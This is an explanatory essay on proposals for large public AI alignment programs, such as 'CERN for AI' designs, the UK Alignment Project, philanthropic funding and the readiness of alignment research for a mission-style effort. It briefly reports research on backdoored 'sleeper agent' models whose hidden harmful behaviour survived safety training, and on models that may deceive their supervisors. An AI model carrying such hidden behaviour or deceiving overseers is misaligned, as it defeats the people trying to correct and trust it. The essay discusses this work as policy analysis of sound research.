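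Brundage's CERN for AI would be a safety program for its first two steps and then a project to build superintelligence. Governments could support the early steps without agreeing to the later ones. He thought they should urgently build the capacity for top-level security even if no merger followed, and having companies test each other's models also seems worth doing without a merger.

Companies could start the project without any of them taking a large risk at any one time. One company might commit 1 percent of its compute, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3 percent. Members could also sign contracts that bind them only once enough others have signed.

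This gradual start fits poorly with one of Brundage's main reasons for a merger. He wanted a project so far ahead of its rivals that it could slow down when safety required it. A project with 1 or 3 percent of its members' compute would have no lead, and the members would keep racing each other with the rest. The project would gain that lead only after most frontier compute had moved into it, which might be too late if AI progress is fast. The contracts could shorten the wait, but they would require the large, sudden commitment that the small steps were meant to avoid.

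Brundage also worried that a merged project could concentrate power. He proposed keeping the capabilities in one place but distributing control over them. Important decisions would need approval from many parties. Randomly chosen citizens might make some of them, so that a country with a secret AI project could not vote to delay everyone else. He wanted the United States to lead, with its closest intelligence allies and the main chip-producing countries joining early. He thought China should not be brought in too late, given its strength in AI and Taiwan's role in making chips.

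Brundage had no settled answer on military uses, expected that the companies would need permission under antitrust law, and left the sharing of commercial rights for others to work out. If the coalition failed to solve safety in time, it could pause, but only for as long as its lead over outsiders lasted. He was not sure that his plan was the right one. He thought a CERN for AI lacked support mainly because nobody had yet written a detailed proposal.

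### Support from the head of an AI company

Any merger would need the consent of people like Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. At Davos in January 2026, a Bloomberg journalist asked him whether he would support a pause if every other large AI company agreed to one. He said, "I think so," and added that he had long hoped for an international equivalent of CERN in which the best minds would take the final steps to AGI together. He wanted philosophers, social scientists and economists involved, as well as technologists. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces his answer from Robert Wright's newsletter.

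Hassabis then explained why it was unlikely to happen soon. He said a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards, and that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment". Wright pointed out that this made the offer easy to make, since nobody expected the other companies to agree. In the quoted exchange, Hassabis did not commit Google DeepMind to giving such a body its models, staff or compute.

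Hassabis seems to have used the comparison in two ways. At Davos, he described a body that would build AGI. In an earlier remark quoted in *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, he called for a "CERN for AGI" to coordinate safety research between countries. That sounds closer to the AI Safety Project, which would leave his company free to keep building frontier models. Advocates who cite him as a supporter should check which body he meant.

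### A European laboratory

The design closest to European politics, which would not need the consent of any American company, came from the International Center for Future Generations (now the Centre for Future Generations). The think tank proposed a laboratory whose core mission would be to solve the scientific problem of trustworthy AI. Its budget would be €30–35 billion over three years to secure competitive compute. Researchers would gather at one main site, and computing would take place at one to five others.

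That comes to roughly €11 billion a year, about eight times what CERN's members contribute. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* estimated that the laboratory would need some 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips" to compete with the leading companies by 2026. That date has now arrived, so a laboratory founded today would presumably need more.

*Building CERN for AI*, the Centre for Future Generations' blueprint, proposes a European laboratory that would pursue several approaches to trustworthy AI in parallel. That makes sense when nobody knows which approach will work, because the program could survive the failure of any one. The design borrows from ARPA, the American defense research agency whose early work led to the internet. ARPA-style agencies give program managers a budget and wide freedom to choose projects and cancel those that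 disappoint. Unlike CERN, the laboratory would be a mission program that backs several uncertain approaches. Its legal form would be a Joint Undertaking, a type of research partnership under EU law.

The think tank ICFG (as it then abbreviated its name) also proposed letting in like-minded countries from outside the EU and sharing the benefits among the governments and businesses that took part.

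The plan also has an economic purpose. The Centre for Future Generations expected the laboratory to promote Europe's prosperity, security, democracy and technological independence. The safety and economic aims could support each other if customers prefer AI they can trust. But a more trustworthy method might also produce a weaker or more expensive model. The laboratory's managers would then have to choose between the safety mission and keeping up with the companies, and they would be under pressure to keep up because their budget was justified by competitiveness.

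Some people doubt that Europe could keep up. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* predicts that, without a pause elsewhere, a new public laboratory would stay two or three generations behind the leaders. It argues more broadly that governments should first agree on red lines and inspections. An unnamed commenter on Silicon Continent, a newsletter about the European economy, claimed to have co-written a "CERN for AI" piece and said they had since moved away from supporting a public effort to compete at the frontier. Because the comment is anonymous, it is only weak evidence that the idea has lost a supporter.

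How much a lag matters depends on the research. Scientists can study how a model represents facts, or test a new training method, on a model that is two generations old, but they need the newest models to find out whether those models deceive their supervisors in ways that older ones could not. A European laboratory with older models would therefore still need some access to the companies' best ones, so it would face the negotiating problem that Ho and colleagues described.

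The table compares the five main designs.

| Design | Would it build frontier models? | What happens to private frontier work? | Who gets the results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Project | No, it borrows them by agreement | Continues | Everyone gets the safety findings; members may license other inventions |
| LAION's petition | Yes, as open-source models | Continues | Everyone, except perhaps for work in the secure laboratories |
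| MAGIC | Yes | Becomes illegal above a compute limit | Outsiders see only what MAGIC has shown to be safe |
| Brundage's merger | Yes, once security and safety work is well under way | Gradually joins the project | Wide access, often to weaker versions of the best models |
| European laboratory | Yes, to compete with the companies | Continues | Participating governments and businesses share the benefits |

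### What the European Union has done with the name

Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, proposed a European AI Research Council in July 2024, in the political guidelines for her second term. The council would pool Europe's resources, "similar to the approach taken with CERN", as Centre for Future Generations' *Why EU’s AI development needs a CERN moment* quotes her. The think tank presented its first design for a CERN for AI less than two months later.

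At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, von der Leyen used the CERN comparison when she announced InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion of public and private investment in AI. It included €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large data centers with around 100,000 advanced chips each, and the Commission likened this partnership to a CERN for AI. The gigafactories are meant to let European companies and scientists train very large models. Alignment researchers might become users, but the €20 billion is an investment in computing capacity, so it doesn't count as spending on safety.

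The plan for a research council turned into RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. The Commission launched a pilot in November 2025 with €107 million from the EU's research budget, about a third of 1 percent of what the Centre for Future Generations had asked for. RAISE is a virtual institute that links existing researchers, data and computing centers. It supports research on AI itself, but much of its purpose is to help scientists in other fields use AI, so the €107 million is an upper limit on the pilot's spending on safety.

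The Centre for Future Generations had urged a more centralized RAISE, with a main site that had its own research teams and computing. The site would take on ambitious projects, such as building more trustworthy general-purpose models, and coordinate researchers elsewhere in Europe. The Centre also wanted strict security and different levels of access for different users, to prevent misuse of the results.

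The Frontier AI Initiative, which the Commission announced in October 2025, brings European companies and researchers together to advance frontier AI, which mainly means capabilities research. It may also produce safety methods, as company laboratories do, but the label "CERN for AI" is not evidence of how much safety work will result.

European researchers had proposed something closer to CERN. CAIRNE, a network of European AI laboratories, campaigned for the idea under its former name, CLAIRE, before von der Leyen adopted the phrase. CLAIRE's *CERN for AI* calls for publicly owned and operated AI infrastructure, along with advanced research and "pre-competitive" development, meaning work that companies can share before they turn it into rival products. Chatham House reports that Holger Hoos, one of the network's founders, described the laboratory as a "beacon" that would attract talent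 from all over the world.

InvestAI falls short of the first demand because it depends heavily on private investors, who will expect a return. RAISE is closer to a public research institution, but a virtual institute does little to attract researchers to one place. Physicists move to Geneva because the collider is there, whereas researchers can join RAISE without leaving their current laboratories.

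## What could a large public program add, and what would it cost?

Governments already pay for some alignment research. The effort closest to what advocates want is the Alignment Project, a fund that the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) started in July 2025 to pay for work by outside researchers anywhere in the world. AISI is a government body that tests the most powerful AI models before companies release them.

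### The Alignment Project

The fund began with a little over £15 million. By February 2026, new backers had raised that to £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The backers include four technology companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. The rest are mostly philanthropies, investors and public bodies, including the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Partner countries can also support their own researchers through the fund. Canada funds projects by four of its researchers this way, according to Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute.

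UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and assigned each of those applicants a research sponsor, who spent four weeks helping to improve the plan and budget. A panel independent of the sponsors then assessed the full proposals, according to UK AISI's *How to apply*. The result was 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. Researchers could also get computing credits, for which Amazon had put up £5 million at the launch, as Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) reported. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after a team has reported on its milestones, which is probably difficult for small groups with salaries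 to cover.

Much of the money went to people from outside computer science. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how incentives could shape an AI system's behavior, and what happens if its designers control what it remembers and forgets. Researchers at Stanford are testing a new optimizer, a procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. Existing optimizers produce strong models, but developers can't easily predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. The Stanford optimizer follows a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training toward safer solutions. LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, got a grant for a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so people can inspect the reasoning.

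The Alignment Project is a grant program that offers more expert help than most. AISI lists its priority research areas and reviews each project's milestones, but has set no goal or deadline for the fund as a whole.

UK AISI planned to open a second round of the fund in the summer of 2026, but this does not appear to have happened. By mid-August, it had closed applications and announced that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. In June, several members of the team that ran the fund, including AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had announced that they were leaving to start a nonprofit called Resolution. The fund had therefore lost some of the people best able to run a second round, whether or not their departures affected AISI's plans.

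### Other public programs

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British agency that backs risky research, has a larger program called Safeguarded AI, with a budget of £59 million according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The program aims for mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do. People would describe the system's surroundings and the safety requirements in precise formal terms, and software would check a proof that the system meets those requirements. ARIA has funded experts in formal verification (proving that software meets its specification) and in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. Safeguarded AI is closer to a mission program than the Alignment Project is, because it pursues one technical approach, but it could fail entirely if that approach does not work for systems as complicated as frontier models.

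In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for AISI. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) counts this as part of a package of more than £415 million for AI security. The rest of the package pays for biosecurity and defenses against cyberattacks. AISI mainly tests models, so £120 million is an upper limit on the new money for alignment.

Several other governments have AI safety institutes, and an international network connects them. The institutes mostly work on ways to test and measure models. This helps alignment researchers, who need to know when a model misbehaves, but the network has no large shared budget or laboratory.

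In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, that called for an effort comparable to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It directed the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into one platform for using AI in science, with priorities that include nuclear energy, biotechnology, critical materials and semiconductors. The order includes security rules for the platform, but it does not make alignment a goal, and it provided no new money by itself.

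### What companies leave undone

A published alignment method is what economists call a public good, because one developer's use of it leaves no less for others and the company that produced it cannot easily keep anyone from using it. That company pays the whole cost of developing the method, while its competitors get it for free. The public also benefits, since an accident with a very capable system could harm people who never bought anything from the company. So a company that weighs only its own costs and benefits will spend less on alignment than the research is worth to everyone. It could keep the method secret and sell it, but then the least careful developers might go without it.

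If this argument is right, companies will spend too little on alignment research, even if they spend a lot. The more useful question is what kind of research they neglect.

When Irving left Google DeepMind for AISI in 2023, he thought most of the technical safety research he would have wanted to do belonged inside a company. In *Reflections on AISI* he calls this "a bad take". Some research does go more smoothly in a company, such as work that needs full access to the internals of the newest models. But he thinks that focusing on this research, along with company culture and some groupthink, has left company teams with a fairly narrow set of strategies, and he is not sure those will be enough.

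Irving had a stake in that conclusion because he was about to start an independent research organization. OpenAI had less reason to agree, but it largely did. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced its grant to the Alignment Project, OpenAI concedes that companies have no particular advantage in many useful kinds of research. It also calls for outside work that would still matter if today's dominant methods stop working as models improve.

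A public program could pursue the kind of research that Resolution plans. Resolution wants reasons to believe, before anyone trains a superintelligence, that good behavior in tests will carry over to situations nobody can control. It describes most company research as reactive, meaning that the methods work but give little insight into when they will fail. A theory that predicted those failures might not improve this year's products, so a company under competitive pressure will tend to postpone working on it.

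Companies also run some experiments with deliberately flawed models, which Hammond wanted researchers to train. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models with hidden harmful behavior and found that standard safety training often failed to remove it. The public-good argument is therefore about how much of this research gets done.

### Access, and the freedom to publish

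Outside researchers also lack equipment. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers them up to $50,000 in credits for work on models with public weights. That can pay for some useful experiments, but Hammond estimated that training GPT-4 cost up to 4,000 times as much.

A bigger budget would fix the shortage of compute, but money alone would not give researchers access to frontier models. Resolution expects that companies may refuse to share their newest models with outsiders who lack strong security, and that a company may not always be free to decide alone. A government is better placed to get access than a university or a charity because it can offer secure facilities, make access a condition of something the company wants, or require it by law. AISI already has priority access to top models, and Britain's new biosecurity initiative is due to receive up to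 £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to techUK. Alignment researchers would benefit from a similar agreement.

Independence might also make it easier to publish bad news. Resolution's founders decided against joining an AI company partly because they might find only obstacles to alignment, and it is "easier to be loud from the outside". A public laboratory with a legal right to publish would not need the permission that employees need from their employer.

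Public money does not guarantee this independence. The Alignment Project takes money from companies whose models its researchers may criticize, and its first-round rules let each funder score applications by its own criteria. OpenAI joined later and said its grant did not influence the selection of projects. A government that wants people to adopt AI might also be reluctant to announce that alignment looks harder than expected. According to Transformer, British officials promoted the fund partly on the grounds that "solving alignment removes one of the largest barriers to AI adoption". A public program would need a charter that let its scientists publish without approval from ministers or companies, except where the details would be dangerous.

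### Has philanthropy already filled the gap?

The public-good argument shows why someone other than the companies should pay, but a charity could do so. Private funding has grown fast. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026.

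Some of Coefficient Giving's individual grants match or exceed the government's entire Alignment Project, which is worth about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of untrustworthy AI, received $36 million in November 2025, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. The people who had run the Alignment Project then received $160 million for their own organization, Resolution, more than four times the project's total. That grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

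These totals include much more than alignment research. Transformer counted about $12 million in technical alignment and oversight grants in 2024 from the same funder, then called Open Philanthropy. That is 7 percent of the $168 million the funder reports for its broader category. The share must be higher in 2026, since Resolution's grant alone is 16 percent of the $1 billion.

Another reason not to leave the field to philanthropy is that much of its new money may depend on the value of AI companies. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution expects a great deal of new money from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. That money could disappear if the companies' shares fell, and some donors might be reluctant to fund research that would lower the share price. Taxes are a more independent source, though the missing second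 round of the Alignment Project suggests that public funding isn't always dependable either.

### The budget in numbers

The table compares existing spending with the figures people have in mind when they invoke the Manhattan Project. Hammond's estimate of the original project's cost, $24 billion in today's money, is lower than some others. The peak-year share of 0.4 percent of GDP comes from Deborah Stine's 2009 study for the Congressional Research Service. The figure for technology companies is Tom's Hardware's total of planned 2026 capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, published after their first-quarter results. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans.

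| Spending | US dollars | Multiple of the Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, first round | 36 million | 1 |
| Safeguarded AI | 79 million | 2 |
| Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution | 160 million | 4 |
| Coefficient Giving's expected commitments for AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2026 | over 1 billion | 28 |
| The whole Manhattan Project, by Hammond's figure | 24 billion | 670 |
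| The Manhattan Project's peak-year share of GDP, in today's US economy | 120 billion a year | 3,300 |
| Planned capital spending of four technology companies in 2026 | 725 billion | 20,000 |

At that rate, the four companies spend as much as the whole Alignment Project every 26 minutes. This shows that the AI industry is rich and public alignment research is tiny beside it, but not how much alignment research would be worth funding. Most of the companies' spending goes to data centers, which they expect to pay for themselves. A fairer comparison would use what AI companies spend on alignment, but they do not publish consistent figures.

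The Manhattan Project figures need a similar adjustment, because most of the money went to factories and only 4 percent to Los Alamos, the bomb's design laboratory. Four percent of $24 billion is just under $1 billion, so Los Alamos cost about as much in total as Coefficient Giving expects to commit in one year. Four percent of $120 billion is $4.8 billion a year, which may be a better target for a government that wants an alignment equivalent of Los Alamos without the factories.

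The Alignment Project's applications also suggest a limit on how much money the field could use. If AISI had given all 800 applicants the maximum £1 million, including those it considered weak, it would have spent £800 million, or about $1.1 billion. That is less than 1 percent of a budget on the scale of the Manhattan Project's peak year. Larger grants would have attracted larger proposals, so the real limit is higher. But even Resolution, whose founders think superintelligence may arrive within a few years, initially sought only $100–150 million. It planned for at least ten times that if its early work succeeded.

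A program that only did research could probably use several billion dollars a year after a few years of growth. To spend $120 billion, a program would also have to build frontier models and the data centers to run them. Building these is why the European laboratory described earlier would cost roughly €11 billion a year. Advocates who ask for Manhattan Project money are therefore asking for a frontier developer, whether or not they intend to.

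### The shortage of experienced researchers

Money is useful only if there are people who know how to use it. Byrd estimated that there were about 500 AI safety researchers worldwide in 2024. There are surely more now, but the organizations with money to spend still complain of a shortage. Coefficient Giving reports more promising projects than people to work on them. Resolution says one bottleneck is a lack of experienced researchers who could help found new organizations.

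New researchers need supervision, and the people who could supervise them are also the ones every project wants to hire. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and does not currently intend to recruit people who still need substantial mentoring. It admits that this could reduce opportunities for early-career researchers. This makes sense for an organization in a hurry, but if every new institute did the same, nobody would train the next group of researchers.

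If the field doubled every two years, growing from 500 people to the 25,000 that Byrd's method implies would take about 11 years, ending around 2035. Even that pace seems optimistic if the quality of supervision is not to fall. Many advocates of a crash program expect AGI well before then. A government could hire faster, but many of the recruits would then be working for people who had only just entered the field.

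Pay is probably an easier problem. AI companies offer their staff shares that could make them very rich, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, claimed in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Few alignment researchers get offers like that. Paying 500 of them $1 million each would cost a program $500 million a year, a small part of a budget in the billions. Civil service pay scales could prevent such salaries, but a legislature can exempt an agency from them or fund an outside organization. Resolution pays well above the norm for nonprofits and universities, though it doesn't try to match company shares.

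Some researchers also care about other things more than pay. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind in 2026 for METR, the nonprofit that examined the Hugging Face attack, after turning down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. He cited the risks of superintelligence, according to DNA India's *'AI can kill us all'* (2026). AISI has recruited over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But location can matter as much as purpose. Irving called AISI his favorite job to date but left to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons. A laboratory at one remote site, or in a capital city far from the AI companies, would lose some people regardless of salary.

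The largest risk is that a new program would mostly move existing researchers around. If it hired 200 of Byrd's 500 researchers, the world would have no more experienced researchers than before. Some would come from companies, as Ho and colleagues feared, and others from small teams that could not survive without them. This can happen quickly, as it did when a better-funded nonprofit hired several senior members of AISI's alignment team at once.

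Moving researchers to a shared center can still be worthwhile. Resolution argues that scientists make faster progress when they work in the same building and talk regularly. If groups with different approaches share ideas only every six months, they will have very few exchanges before superintelligence arrives. Resolution also argues that a large organization would spread the cost of security over many projects. These are good reasons for a few large centers, but each center would have to achieve more than its staff could have achieved in their previous workplaces.

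### Replies to the talent problem

Advocates answer that the program could also hire people from outside alignment research. The Manhattan Project took physicists, chemists and engineers from other work, and the Alignment Project has already brought in economists. Mathematicians may follow, since Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medalist, to set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Researchers who switch fields already have years of research experience, so they need less supervision than students.

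The 800 applications to AISI suggest that many people would work on alignment if funding were available. They are weaker evidence of how many are ready to do useful work, since AISI shortlisted only about one in eight, though some of the rest may have been good researchers whose projects did not fit the fund. Even established scientists need someone to explain which alignment problems are worth their time. In the Alignment Project, a sponsor does this for four weeks, which costs far less than a permanent supervisor, so the arrangement seems worth copying on a larger scale.

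Another reply is to spend more of the money on compute. An experienced researcher who can run 20 experiments instead of two may learn more without any new colleagues. Coefficient Giving now encourages the groups it funds to ask for larger compute budgets, and $52 million of Resolution's grant depends on how its hiring and compute needs develop. Extra compute helps most in experimental work. A mathematician who is stuck on how to define the problem will gain less from it, at least if she works alone.

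The newest reply is that AI systems could do much of the research, in which case spending on compute would buy labor as well as equipment. Resolution expects most of its impact to come from automation, although its founders are not confident that automation will work in time. They think AI systems still lack the best researchers' judgment about which theorems to prove and which experiments to run. A program could pay for the equivalent of thousands of extra assistants, but it would still need experienced people to choose their tasks and catch their mistakes.

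## Is alignment understood well enough to be run as a mission?

Experienced researchers can help a program only if they know what to work on, and many critics of a crash program on alignment think nobody knows that yet. They argue that a mission program speeds up research only when the route to the goal is already fairly clear. Alignment has no agreed theory, and researchers do not even agree on how to state the problem. The critics therefore expect that a government that spent billions on it would get institutes, conferences and papers, but little that made AI safer.

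The claim that mission programs need a clear route to their goal is too strong, because some without one have produced valuable science, though rarely the results they promised. The claim that alignment lacks such a route is right about superintelligence but much weaker for the faults of today's models.

### When can money buy progress?

Levin and Maas state the claim about mission programs most precisely. They wrote about building AGI, but their reasoning applies to any research goal. If the American government had spent 4 percent of GDP, or even 40 percent, on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it probably still would not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody would have known what to spend the money on. Ten years later, physicists had divided the job into problems, such as isotope separation and explosive lenses, that separate teams could work on at the same time.

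Levin and Maas call this divisibility the "surface area" of a problem, a term they take from a guide for alignment researchers. When the surface area is small, progress depends on a chain of theoretical insights, and if a thousand researchers joined, most would have to wait for the next one. A large surface area lets researchers work on separate parts at once, so a government can speed up progress with more funding. A field reaches its "runway" once a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project could finish the remaining work within several years.

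Governments can misjudge whether a problem is understood well enough to be run as a mission. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $100 million a year between 1983 and 1993 on its Strategic Computing Initiative, which pursued something like AGI. Levin and Maas think DARPA wrongly believed that a large, concentrated effort could achieve AGI, when it had only a primitive understanding of what AGI would involve.

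Some problems may never reach a stage where mostly engineering remains, because one late discovery solves them. Levin and Maas doubt that AGI is like this, since the Manhattan Project, Apollo, the Human Genome Project and the Large Hadron Collider all needed large-scale engineering. But that sample is biased, because governments start large projects for problems that seem to need them. It leaves out the problems that a single mathematician solved. If alignment is that kind of problem, a crash program would be a poor investment whenever it started.

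### Six criteria, applied to alignment

Levin and Maas list six signs that a field is close to its "runway", the stage at which a Manhattan Project-style effort could greatly shorten the time to a solution. They call the list rough, but checking a field against it is more useful than asking whether the field is "mature".

Alignment lacks a roadmap, meaning a set of sub-problems whose solutions would together achieve the goal. A field nearly ready to be run as a mission would have one. Byrd, who wants a crash project, wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet define what alignment would mean. The usual definition, that a system reliably does what its developers or users intend, is precise enough to classify a chatbot that lies as misaligned, but it does not specify what "reliably" requires in situations that no tester foresaw. Researchers have identified some sub-problems, such as how to supervise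 work that people cannot check unaided, but nobody has shown that solving all of them would be enough.

Researchers should also know their field's "production function", or how much progress a given amount of money, data or compute will produce. AI companies have a fair idea of this for capabilities because they can measure how a model's performance improves with more training compute. Alignment researchers have no comparable measurements for aligning superintelligence because they have no agreed unit for measuring success.

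The criterion of capital intensiveness concerns what the money has to buy. Buying twice as many chips gives a program twice as much computing, but Levin and Maas warn that hiring twice as many scientists does not double the number of theoretical advances. Alignment theory therefore does badly on this criterion, while experimental work does better.

Alignment does best on parallelism, because researchers are already trying several approaches at once. ARIA is looking for mathematical guarantees, LawZero is designing a different kind of AI, and others are studying how existing models work internally. If one approach failed, the others could continue. But these are mostly alternative solutions to the same problem, so funding all of them raises the chance that one works without making that one finish any sooner.

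Most sciences correct their mistakes by testing and revising, and they do so sooner when feedback is fast. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until experiments and a better theory forced them to give it up. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that there is no safe feedback for superintelligence. The decisive test in alignment would be to let a powerful system act where it could do serious harm, and the first mistake might be catastrophic. Researchers therefore have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal.

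Finally, if leading scientists admit that they would not know how to use a vastly larger budget, the field is probably not ready for one. Resolution's founders began with a fairly small request, and would presumably have asked for much more if they had thought they already had a roadmap.

By these criteria, research on aligning a superintelligence looks more like nuclear physics in 1932 than in 1942. But the criteria only test whether an enormous budget could solve the problem in a few years, and a program could fail them and still be worth funding.

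### The war on cancer

The American war on cancer is a good test of what happens when a government starts a mission too early. In his January 1971 State of the Union address, President Nixon called for the kind of effort that had produced the atomic bomb and the moon landing, and that December he signed the National Cancer Act. According to the Lasker Foundation, the act provided $1.59 billion for cancer research and control over three years and gave the director of the National Cancer Institute broad authority to plan a national program.

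*Cancer Crusade* (Rettig, 1977) traces the law to a small group of well-connected private citizens led by the philanthropist Mary Lasker. They overcame opposition from the National Institutes of Health and most biomedical scientists. A panel advising the Senate had admitted that researchers did not fully understand cancer, but argued that the previous decade's discoveries had opened far more promising lines of research than ever before, and that only a national program could exploit them. Advocates of an alignment program make much the same argument today.

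Sol Spiegelman, who directed Columbia University's Institute of Cancer Research, thought the science was not ready. According to a much later essay on the history website Bunk, he compared the effort to "trying to land a man on the moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity". The comparison fits because NASA did not have to discover new physics to plan Apollo.

The program did not eradicate cancer, and some of its supporters had known a quick cure was unlikely. Benno Schmidt, the investment banker who chaired the Senate's panel, recalled in 1995 that researchers "clearly needed fundamental basic research" before they could hope for cures. Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible?*, which quotes him, credits the Act with paying for much of that research. Within ten years Harold Varmus and Michael Bishop had found the first cancer-causing genes in people's own cells. By about 2021 a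 third of cancer patients were receiving immunotherapy, which uses the immune system to fight the disease. The Act also created a network of research centers, which had grown to 69 by 2016, according to Fred Hutch's *Nixon's War on Cancer* (2016).

Memorial Sloan Kettering has a stake in this judgment, since it is a cancer hospital and research center and Schmidt sat on its board. Some of the discoveries would surely have come without the Act, though nobody can say how many. Still, the record is hard to reconcile with the claim that spending on an immature science produces activity but no results. The war on cancer produced results largely because it supported basic biology as well as the search for cures.

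The timetable of cancer research is much less encouraging for alignment. A cancer treatment that arrives 30 years late still helps people who get the disease afterwards, but an alignment method that arrives after an uncontrollable superintelligence may help nobody. Leaders in cancer research also kept promising too much. In 2015, the president of Fred Hutch, a cancer center in Seattle, called it plausible that cures for most or all cancers were ten years away. Those ten years have passed, and doctors still cannot cure many common cancers once they have spread.

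### The Human Brain Project

The European Commission made a similar mistake in 2013 when it launched the Human Brain Project, a ten-year program with a planned budget of about €1 billion. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, wanted to simulate an entire human brain on a supercomputer. Neuroscientists disagreed about how much biological detail such a simulation would need and how they would learn anything from it.

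In July 2014 neuroscientists published an open letter to the Commission, which more than 800 people eventually signed. The project's leaders had just cut back research on cognition, and the signatories objected that the project was too narrow and badly governed. Many threatened to boycott it. In 2015 a mediation committee agreed with much of their criticism. It found that Markram's team and the Commission had overstated what the project could achieve, and it recommended a new governance structure.

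The reorganized project ended in 2023 after spending around €600 million. It never simulated a human brain, but it produced detailed brain atlases, computers with brain-inspired chips, and a digital platform that neuroscientists share. Some of its researchers built computer models of individual patients' brains to help surgeons plan epilepsy operations. These results are useful, though ordinary grants might have yielded several of them without the dispute.

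When the science is immature, committing an alignment mission to a single theory is probably more dangerous than giving it a large budget. American cancer researchers had a broad goal and could change their methods as they learned more. Markram committed the Human Brain Project to one method early, and his colleagues had to fight to widen the project.

### One customer and one target

A mission can also go wrong when the government will not be the user of the result. Mowery, Nelson and Martin (2010), in *Technology policy and global warming*, used this argument against proposals for a Manhattan Project on clean energy. Unlike the bomb and the moon landing, clean energy has no single technical target or customer. It has to suit many different buyers, from power companies to dairy farmers, most of whom already own equipment that works. Early versions of a new technology are usually expensive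 and unreliable, and improve through years of use. Grossman, in *The Apollo fallacy and its effect on US energy policy*, reports that several Apollo-like energy programs were tried and all failed at high cost.

Alignment falls somewhere between the bomb and clean energy. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a new method would need very few adopters. But there is no single device to finish, because a method that works on one generation of models may fail on the next. Researchers would have to keep improving it as long as companies kept building more capable systems.

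Acting as the customer for research does not help a government that lacks expertise in it. In 1971 a British report argued that ministries should commission research as customers, and the government moved a substantial part of the Medical Research Council's funds to the health department. According to Mowery and colleagues, the department did not know enough to say what research it wanted. The government abandoned the arrangement for medical research in 1981. An energy or defense ministry that tried to commission a solution to alignment could easily have the same trouble.

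### Would more researchers help?

Alignment researchers disagree about whether their field could make good use of a large budget. Yudkowsky argued in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* that it could not. He thought most people in the field choose problems on which they can appear to succeed, because they get more funding when they publish a success and may fail for years if they try something harder. He also thought the field had no way to recognize real progress, so a billion dollars would produce mostly noise and drown out the little good work that existed.

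Yudkowsky's complaint about incentives applies to a lot of academic science, including cancer research, which has made progress anyway. But doctors eventually find out whether a cancer treatment helps patients live longer. If alignment researchers can't tell good work from bad, extra staff could make the field worse, because the few people with good judgment would have to spend their time reading everyone else's papers. How far Yudkowsky is right depends on whether anyone can confirm that an apparent solution works.

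In 2023, Divyansh Kaushik and Matt Korda, both then at the Federation of American Scientists, remarked that ten thousand researchers would have ten thousand different ideas of what AI safety means. Some of this disagreement is about priorities, such as whether disinformation or losing control of superintelligence matters more, and a government can settle it by choosing what to fund. Other disagreements, such as why a model deceives people or whether a given method would stop it, are scientific, and officials can't settle them by making a decision.

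These disputes matter more to a mission than to a grant agency, which can fund both sides, because a mission director has to tell researchers what to work on. In the Human Brain Project, the director settled such a dispute too early.

### Running a program without a roadmap

Advocates can accept all of this and argue for a program whose managers back several approaches at once, as the Centre for Future Generations proposed for its European laboratory. American support for computing after 1945 was somewhat similar, in that several military and civilian agencies paid for it and none controlled the whole strategy. Mowery and colleagues credit this variety with letting engineers explore many alternatives while nobody knew which would work. The armed forces also bought early computers and semiconductors, and often required the makers to share production know-how with a second supplier, so that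 no firm had the only working method.

The armed forces found out quickly whether the machines they had bought worked. A manager of alignment projects often has no such test, and it is hard to cancel a project when nobody can show that it has failed. Pursuing several approaches in parallel is still better than pursuing only one, but it works best where results are easy to check.

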